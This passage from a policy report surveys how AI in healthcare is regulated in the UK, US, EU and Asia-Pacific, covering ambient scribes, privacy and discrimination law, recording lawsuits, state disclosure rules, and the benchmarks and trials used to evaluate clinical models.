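Official sources disagree about how binding the standards are. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, in its version for developers, calls compliance "legally required". But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must still only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has strengthened the underlying law, which since July 2025 has contained a duty to comply with information standards. Since February 2026, that duty can also extend to IT suppliers.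 NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

The standards also need new content. NHS England held 11 focus groups with makers, care providers and safety officers in 2025, and all of them said AI governance was missing. The groups also said there weren't sufficient mechanisms for checking compliance. NHS England acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately address the new kinds of risk that AI and ambient scribes bring.

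### Scribes that did not comply

By mid-2025, clinicians were already using scribes that hadn't met these standards. In June, NHS England told providers to stop using them, Tech Monitor reported. In the same notice, it interpreted device law more strictly than the MHRA would a year later. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents GPs, the notice required at least Class I status for any scribe that summarised consultations.

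NHS England warned in a letter that liability for non-compliant products would fall on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, 2025). Such products still seem to be on the market. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written for GPs' representatives, said that many suppliers approaching practices had not yet shown that they met core NHS requirements.

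NHS England then set up a national registry of scribe suppliers, which opened in January 2026. The notice announcing it, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), required Class I status. The MHRA's July guidance removed the basis for applying that rule to plain summarisers.

Doctors objected to the guidance. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls it a departure from the registry's earlier requirement. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports critics' complaint that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

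When a scribe doesn't count as a medical device, the oversight lost is mostly after sale. Nobody outside the company had to check even a Class I scribe before sale, and experts advising the Airlock noted that registration doesn't include verifying a product's stated purpose. But the maker of a device must monitor it in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, while the maker of a non-device scribe has no such duty under device law. If a scribe invented an allergy in a note and the patient got the wrong treatment as a result, the regulator might never hear of it.

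In its current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tries to make up for this through purchasing. Before using a scribe, a provider should complete its DCB0160 documents and a data protection assessment, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents, and make sure users will approve every output. Pilots may last up to four months, and suppliers must still comply during them. The provider should also collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the maker's, and check that the scribe works for people with different accents.

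Suppliers on the registry certify themselves. NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any of them, so a hospital still has to read the evidence.

The MHRA and NHS England wrote jointly to hospital leaders on the day the scribe guidance appeared. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), tells boards to review any new function that might turn a scribe into a medical device. It also recommends contracts that let the hospital audit the supplier and manage model updates. This advice is sensible because a software update can change a scribe's legal status, but a small GP practice has little power to negotiate such terms.

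### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the commission published its final recommendations a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would enter care under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had performed safely. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to their safety records, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

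Staged authorisation resembles an approach the FDA is considering, in which a maker provides less evidence before sale and more afterwards. The British version would introduce a product first in hospitals that had shown they were ready for it, so fewer patients would be exposed to early failures. This depends on finding enough such hospitals. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which supported the commission's research, said the "real test" will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale.

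HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's view that manufacturers self-certify many AI products as Class I, which leaves the risks poorly understood, and that some of these products may need more oversight before use. The commission recommends a clearer definition of a medical device, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and contracts that divide responsibilities between manufacturers and hospitals. These recommendations are not law, and a separate response from across government was promised on the official page of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026).

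The draft device regulations could bring some changes sooner. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* notes that the draft's classification rules expressly address software, which could move some products out of Class I. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*, adoption was expected in late 2026. The draft would also give devices authorised in Australia, Canada or the United States an easier route into Great Britain.

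### Rules in South Korea, China, Australia and Singapore

South Korea was early to write guidance specifically for generative AI medical devices. In January 2025, its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline explaining which generative AI products count as medical devices and what makers must submit for approval. The FDA was still asking for comments on similar questions 19 months later.

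In 2022, China's National Health Commission issued rules on online care that forbid AI software from replacing the doctor in a consultation. The rules also ban automatically generated prescriptions, so the treating doctor must write each one. Because these are limits on medical practice, they apply whether or not the software is approved as a medical device.

China's device regulator is unusual in classifying AI software partly by where its data comes from. Under its 2021 classification principles, AI software is a device if it analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that uses only other information, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms, is generally not a device. A model that diagnoses from conversation alone could therefore avoid device review in China, although such models worry regulators elsewhere.

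Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration takes much the same view of scribes as the MHRA. A scribe is a medical device if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention, but not if it only transcribes or summarises. The agency also regulates chatbots whose makers give them a medical purpose. Since 2021, Australia has exempted some decision-support software from registration if it only makes recommendations to professionals and doesn't replace their judgement. Exempt products are still devices and must meet basic safety requirements.

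In 2021, Singapore's health ministry and device regulator published good-practice guidelines for AI in healthcare, for both hospitals and developers. The guidelines complement device law but aren't binding, and they predate the spread of LLMs. The other Asia-Pacific rules are also at least a year old, so makers should check for amendments.

### The World Health Organization's guidance

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, its guidance on large multimodal models, which accept more than one type of input, such as text and images. It makes more than 40 recommendations, but they are not binding, and the WHO can't penalise a government or company that ignores them.

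The WHO wants developers to involve patients and health workers from the early stages of design and to build models for well-defined tasks that they can perform accurately. The advice about well-defined tasks fits a product such as a scribe better than the general-purpose model it is built on, which has no defined task.

The WHO makes its most demanding recommendations to governments. It advises them to assign a regulator to assess and approve models for healthcare, and to require independent audits after release when a model is used on a large scale. It also suggests that governments offer developers public computing power and datasets in return for following ethical principles. It advises deployers to keep models out of unsuitable settings and tell users about known risks and errors.

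The recommendation on approval goes further than any regime described so far. Regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain all assess the medical product, but none requires a foundation model's developer to show that the model is safe for medical use.

### One scribe under six sets of rules

Suppose a scribe listens to a consultation, writes the note and adds a likely diagnosis for the doctor to consider. It doesn't analyse images or the sound of the patient's voice.

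| Place | Is the diagnostic function a device? | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not if it meets all four decision-support criteria | None if excluded or under enforcement discretion; otherwise usually the FDA |
| EU | Yes, Class IIa or higher | Notified body |
| Great Britain | Yes, Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, otherwise Class I | Approved body for Class IIa; none for Class I |
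| South Korea | Yes, if the maker intends it for diagnosis | Device authorities, according to risk class |
| China | Probably not, if it uses only the conversation | None if it isn't a device |
| Australia | Yes | None if the decision-support exemption applies; otherwise the regulator |

A vendor that wanted to sell this scribe widely might show the doctor the evidence behind each suggestion. In the United States, that could mean the function is no longer regulated as a device. In Britain, it would help the vendor argue for Class I, because the doctor would rely less on the software's conclusion. It would make little difference to device status in the EU or China. The vendor could instead remove the diagnosis and sell a tool that only summarises, which would probably not be regulated as a device in most of these places.

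## Privacy, discrimination, disclosure and insurance rules that apply without device status

A tool can fall outside device law and still leave its user with legal duties. Suppose the example hospital is in the United States and uses its model to draft replies to patients, use (b). A clinician can check the basis of each draft, so the software isn't a device. Several kinds of rule still bind the hospital:

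- HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers the patient information that the model receives.
- State recording laws apply if the hospital also uses the model as a scribe.
- Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination against patients.
- Some states require providers to tell patients about the use of AI.

Insurers that use models to decide whether to pay for care face further limits.

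### What HIPAA requires of a hospital and its supplier

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. The law covers health plans, claims clearinghouses, providers that bill electronically, and their "business associates", the outside firms that handle identifiable patient information for them. A company that hosts a language model for a hospital becomes a business associate once it receives a patient's message. If the hospital runs an open model on its own servers, no outside firm receives the data.

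HIPAA permits many uses of patient information for treatment, payment and running the organisation, and *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* notes that it isn't a blanket consent rule for scribes. It does require a written contract with each business associate. The contract must:

- define how the vendor may use and disclose the information,
- make the vendor safeguard it and report breaches,
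- hold subcontractors to the same restrictions,
- support patients' rights to see and correct their records,
- open the vendor's relevant records to the health department,
- require the vendor to return or destroy the information at the end, if feasible,
- let the hospital end the contract over a serious violation.

A scribe company may pass each transcript to the supplier of its foundation model, in which case the subcontractor term requires an agreement with that supplier too. None of the required terms covers the quality of what the model writes.

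A vendor that wants to train its own products on patients' data will usually try to de-identify the data first, because HIPAA does not apply to de-identified information. The Safe Harbor method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most dates and most geographic detail below state level. Whoever uses it must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a statistical expert can determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis.

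Safe Harbor suits a table of laboratory results better than a conversation. Its list of identifiers that must be removed includes voice prints, so a vendor can't simply keep the audio. The list also covers any other unique identifying characteristic, and software that strips names from a transcript may miss a remark that the patient is the town's mayor. A vendor may de-identify a hospital's data only if their contract permits it, so the hospital should check for that clause before signing.

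### Consumer apps and the European approach

HIPAA usually doesn't cover what people type into a consumer chatbot, because the company isn't acting for a hospital or an insurer. Someone who uploads their records to ChatGPT Health creates a copy that HIPAA doesn't protect, although the hospital's copy stays protected. HIPAA does apply if they describe their symptoms to the hospital's own chatbot (use (d)).

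Other laws fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about breaches, including disclosures users never authorised. In 2023, the discount drug service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million over allegations that it had broken this rule by sharing users' health data with advertisers. Washington State's My Health My Data Act also lets consumers sue. In much of the country, though, users depend heavily on the company's own privacy policy.

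The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whoever holds it, so it covers consumer chatbot companies as well as hospitals. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. A hospital can usually rely on the exception for care under professional secrecy, while a chatbot company will normally need the user's explicit consent. The hospital must also have a contract with its supplier and assess the risks before processing health data on a large scale. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, which could include refusing to pay for treatment. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

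European law also has a stricter standard for anonymity. Data that satisfies Safe Harbor may still be personal data under the GDPR if someone could reasonably identify the patient. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space will let developers apply for permits to train models on health data in secure computing environments, and patients will be able to opt out.

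### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so those who object to AI scribes have sued under state privacy laws and the federal wiretap law. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* explains that California's newer AI laws deal mostly with disclosure and deception, not with recording in the exam room. The plaintiffs therefore rely on the state's Invasion of Privacy Act, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

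Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, filed a proposed class action in November 2025 over the alleged recording of exam room conversations without consent. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that he learned of the recording when he read the notes from his July appointment. Sharp had begun using Abridge's AI scribe that April. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent. If that is true, the scribe may have written the false consent record. A second California case, Stewart v. Kurien, makes a similar allegation (Holland & Knight, 2026).

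The suit against Sharp cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. At that rate, 10,000 recorded visits could in theory cost a hospital $50 million, which is probably far more than it would save on documentation.

Three more suits followed in 2026:

- In April, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) objects both to the recording and to the transmission of the conversations to outside systems. The claims also rest on California's medical confidentiality law and the federal Wiretap Act, according to HIPAA Journal.
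- Another proposed class action accuses healthcare providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, as O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported in November.
- Also in November, Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, described a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products without proper consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

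Ohio generally allows a recording if one participant consents, and the clinician can be that participant. That may be why the Dayton complaint focuses so heavily on what the vendor did with the recordings afterwards.

None of these suits seems to have produced a ruling on the merits yet, but a ruling outside healthcare suggests how a court could decide one question they raise. In August 2025, a federal judge in California let wiretapping claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant took telephone orders for restaurants. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains that the judge adopted a "capability" test, which treats a vendor as a third party listening in, rather than as an extension of the business it serves, if the vendor is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. A scribe vendor that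 reserves the right to improve its products with recordings would have a weak defense under that test. Other judges have treated such vendors as extensions of their customers.

A hospital can avoid most of this risk by asking for consent before recording. One California health system requires explicit consent from everyone present, according to *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*. The health system also tells clinicians to stop recording if the conversation turns to abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming care, because state law restricts the sharing of data on these topics.

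Patients may not be able to hear the recordings that AI scribes make of their visits. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a 2026 ruling by a Washington State judge that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is similar to handwritten notes. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but if they follow it, a patient who thinks the scribe invented something will have trouble checking the note against what the doctor said.

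### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals and many insurers. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* describes the definition as intentionally broad, including any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decision-making. A paper flowchart for triage counts, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* points out, as does a tool that analyses medical necessity, but software for booking appointments doesn't.

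The regulation forbids discrimination through such tools. Since 1 May 2025, it has also required organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

This duty suits a risk score with 12 listed variables, but a language model has no such list. A model that reads a patient's record will almost always receive the patient's age and sex, so a cautious hospital would treat every such model as covered. A model may also respond to a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood, and it isn't clear that these "measure" anything in the regulation's sense. A hospital could test for such effects by changing only the name in a set of messages and comparing the model's drafts, but the regulation doesn't prescribe any test.

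Enforcement is uncertain. Shortly before the identification duty took effect, the American College of Radiology noted that the department had reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website, which made its intentions less clear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that the department confirmed in June 2026 that it won't enforce them. The court's decision left the regulation's other requirements intact, according to Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026), so the duty on decision support tools still applies.

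### The federal requirement to explain predictive tools, and its removal

A hospital needs information from a tool's maker to find out what inputs the tool uses. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a rule called HTI-1 that required some makers to provide this information. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for health records software, and hospitals generally buy certified software because Medicare's programmes for electronic records depend on it.

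Under HTI-1, certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: the tool's developer and funding, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it used specific demographic data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the software, and developers had to manage the tools' risks. HTI-1 defined predictive tools broadly enough to cover a language model that recommends care, but it didn't apply to a chatbot that a doctor opened in a separate browser window.

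ONC proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still removed both the source attributes and the risk management requirements for AI, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

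ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records software, said that several of ONC's adjustments would help developers and providers, but did not single out the AI provisions. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the information's actual readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee tools, not clinicians at the bedside.

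The commenters have the better argument. Low use by busy clinicians is weak evidence of the information's value to a committee that reads it once before buying. Leaving safety to the FDA also doesn't cover software that Congress has excluded from the agency's authority. Under the discrimination rule, hospitals are now expected to identify tools that use demographic data, just as ONC stops requiring vendors to disclose which tools do. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost.

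Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again with every model update. Small clinics, like small GP practices in Britain, will have little power to insist.

### State laws on disclosure and insurance denials

The most relevant state laws are in California and Texas. Two require telling patients about the use of AI, and one covers insurers. Texas's SB 1188, one of the two disclosure laws, also requires practitioners to review what AI produces.

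| Law | Who it covers | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information | Say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human | Existing licensing penalties for facilities and clinics; discipline by a medical board for doctors |
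| Texas HB 149, since January 2026 | Providers that use AI in relation to a health service or treatment | Tell the patient by the date of first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation that the provider doesn't fix within 60 days of notice; $80,000 to $200,000 per incurable one |
| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record | Tell patients, and review the records that AI creates | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending on intent and financial gain |
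| California SB 1120, since January 2025 | Health plans and insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary | Leave any denial, delay or change on grounds of medical necessity to a licensed clinician | Fines by state regulators; wilful violations by a health plan can be a crime |

AB 3030 requires the notice to appear at the start of a letter or email, to stay on screen throughout an online chat, and to be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

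AB 3030's exemption for messages reviewed by a clinician covers most drafted replies. It sensibly gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician involved, but the law doesn't define an adequate review. A nurse can remove the need for a notice by rewriting a draft or by glancing at it for three seconds. Patients whose messages were barely checked have the most need to know that AI wrote them, but may never be told.

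The Texas laws have no such exemption. HB 149 is broad enough to cover an AI scribe, although the required disclosure, that the person is interacting with an AI system, fits a chatbot better than software a doctor uses in the background. A sentence in the forms patients sign at their first visit might satisfy this requirement, but patients would learn from it only that the hospital uses AI, not which messages the AI wrote.

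PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026) reported in November that Louisiana, Rhode Island and California are creating new requirements for AI scribes. Since November 2025, New Mexico has required counsellors who use AI to address consent, human oversight and clients' right to opt out. Other state laws restrict therapy bots and chatbots that pose as clinicians.

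Besides requiring a human decision, SB 1120 requires the software to account for the individual patient's medical history and circumstances and bars it from relying only on data about groups. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance and let regulators inspect the software. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar limits. However, state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these employers cover most US workers who have job-based insurance.

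State insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare either. Its WISeR pilot uses AI from six vendors to help decide prior authorisation requests in six states, and the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. According to Nonalgorithmic, records released in October 2026 show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the vendors in the pilot's first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians approved about 58% of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. The pilot sends requests that the AI doesn't approve to a clinician, so its non-approvals weren't final denials. But the figures show how many patients would lose out if an insurer skipped the review.

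### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and called for Congress to pass a national framework.

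An executive order can't override a state statute. Only Congress or the courts can, and Congress doesn't seem to have passed a general override by early December 2026. Hospitals and insurers should therefore keep complying with the laws in the table. Even a federal law aimed at AI rules would probably not stop the recording suits over scribes, because California's recording law dates from 1967 and doesn't mention AI.

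### The example hospital's drafted replies

Suppose a patient asks about a potassium result through the hospital's portal. The supplier's model reads the message and the patient's record, then drafts an answer, which a nurse edits and sends.

The hospital needs a business associate agreement with the supplier, and should make sure the agreement doesn't let the supplier reuse the message to train other products. Recording laws don't matter much here because nobody recorded a conversation. The draft helps with a clinical decision, so the hospital has to consider whether the model treats some groups of patients worse. At least after 28 December, the hospital can get the source attributes only if its contract provides for them.

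In California, the hospital doesn't need to include an AI notice if a nurse reviews the draft. Review by a medical assistant probably wouldn't be enough, because the state doesn't license medical assistants. If the software sent replies without review, each message would need the notice, and the software would probably also count as a medical device. In Texas, the hospital should tell the patient about the AI whether or not a nurse checks the draft.

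The hospital could do all of this and still send wrong answers. For example, a model could satisfy Section 1557 even if it gave equally bad advice to every group of patients. None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for drafts, requires a test before the first patient receives one, or specifies how long a reviewer should spend on each. They also don't require the hospital to track how often clinicians correct the drafts or to report harmful ones to a regulator.

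Consumer protection law covers the claims vendors make about accuracy, not accuracy itself, so a vendor that publishes no error rate avoids being challenged over one. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures it advertises.

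## Testing a model before it is used in care

A hospital that buys a tool not covered by medical device law has to decide for itself how to test it. Hospitals usually start with tests that can't harm anyone and involve patients only once the earlier results look good.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Public benchmarks**: a shared set of questions or cases | Whether a model is worth considering | How the finished product does on this hospital's patients |
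| **Local records**: the hospital's own past cases | Errors on local patients, abbreviations and guidelines | What clinicians do with the output |
| **Shadow deployment**: live cases, with outputs hidden | Speed, missing data, how many alerts the tool would raise | Whether anyone would act on the alerts |
| **Supervised pilot**: a few clinicians use the tool under close checking | Whether the tool fits the work and people keep using it | Whether care is better than without it |
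| **Controlled trial**: some clinicians or patients get the tool and others don't | The tool's effect on care | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### Exam questions and the benchmarks that replaced them

Developers used to advertise their models' scores on medical exam questions, but those scores are now mostly of historical interest. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported a score of 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of licensing exams. MedQA is now saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the leading models.

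OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 conversations about health instead of exam questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for grading the replies to each conversation, about 48,000 in all. Each criterion is worth a number of points, and some subtract points for a harmful or misleading statement. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks each reply against the criteria. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, averaged over all the conversations.

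A score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the replies were safe, because a reply can collect many small points and still leave out the most important advice, such as to call an ambulance. Averages also hide the worst results. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that scores fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

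HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench, covers questions from clinicians. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the benchmark. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark adjusts scores for length, since a reply's length can influence an automated grader.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, in the launch results, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians but 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians' written replies scored 43.7. The same model's score differed by about 11 points between the two setups, so a hospital has good reason to test the product it will install.

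The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original HealthBench rewards exhaustive, risk-averse replies, which busy doctors rarely write. The low scores also don't measure ordinary error rates. About a third of the cases came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). OpenAI also built the benchmark it used to compare its own models with competitors'.

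### How MedHELM scores models, and some current results

MedHELM, which comes mainly from Stanford, covers more of a hospital's work. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from writing notes to assigning billing codes, and assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them. Answers are marked right or wrong in 22 of the benchmarks, while the other 13 ask for free text, which a "jury" of three language models scores. The main ranking uses the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model beats another on the same benchmark.

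The models in the 2025 paper are out of date, but the pattern in their scores is still useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored highest on communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89) and writing notes (0.74 to 0.85). They scored lower on decision support (0.61 to 0.76) and lowest on administration (0.53 to 0.63), although administrative tools often get the least scrutiny. A hospital shouldn't read too much into the scores for a single category, because 15 of the 22 groups of tasks were tested with only one benchmark each.

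More recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent composite of several tests. It ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (58) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (52). Some of the tests are general and have little to do with medicine, such as one on automating customer support.

Tasks inside a patient record system are much harder for models than conversations. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on 100 such tasks. The best model in its May results, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of them on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts when given three. If it had been equally likely to fail at every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 10% of them. So the model seems to be reliable on some tasks and not on others, and a hospital needs to find out which.

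### Contamination and model graders

A model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out if the benchmark's questions were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Bedi and colleagues keep 14 of their datasets private, partly for this reason, but outsiders can't easily check a private test. Testing on a hospital's own recent records is a better safeguard, as long as the vendor hasn't trained on them.

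Model graders are a further weakness. Bedi and colleagues report that their jury agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they checked only 56 outputs, and the plausible range for the jury's figure is 0.10 to 0.69. On visit notes, which matter most for use (a), the jury agreed with clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.31 against 0.46).

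Simple mistakes in running a benchmark can also make its results wrong. OpenAI says in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it revised the model's HealthBench values 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

### Local records, shadow deployment and a pilot

A test on local records shows whether a good benchmark score holds for a hospital's own patients. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, for example, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models sort messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The example hospital could test its drafted replies, use (b), in the same way with a few hundred old messages. The symptom chatbot, use (d), would also need testing by members of the public, as in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne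 and colleagues, 2026).

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone through most of the later stages of testing in public. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at each step of a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it.

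*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool. Penda first audited 100 random cases in which clinicians had used an early version. Its reviewers rated 85 of the outputs good or outstanding and 14 neutral, and found none unsafe. One case had too little documentation to assess.

To get a baseline, Penda ran the next version of the tool in shadow mode for clinicians without access to it, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Clinicians with the tool were mostly working as they had before, which Penda couldn't have learned from the quality of the alerts alone.

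Penda used the same month as a pilot. It watched clinicians at work and found that the tool slowed down when many visits happened at once, so advice arrived after the clinician had moved on. Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. It then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%.

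*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in an emergency department, found that the tool was safe to integrate but that clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a tool that helped decide which surgical patients needed shared medical care. It handled 6,193 cases, but physicians gave feedback on only 17%, so its reported sensitivity of 94% may not hold for the rest.

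### Fewer errors

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at 15 clinics access to AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups in early 2025. The headline total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones involved the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

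| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The difference is large enough to matter, but the physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more may make the records look better without improving care as much. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

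The team also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. It agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other, but its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. A model grader can therefore pass the usual check of agreement with physicians and still overstate the result. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 and the model inside AI Consult, both made by OpenAI, favour the same kind of note.

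### No clear effect on patients' health

In the same study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Most patients got better even though the raters found many errors, which suggests that many of the errors made little difference to short illnesses.

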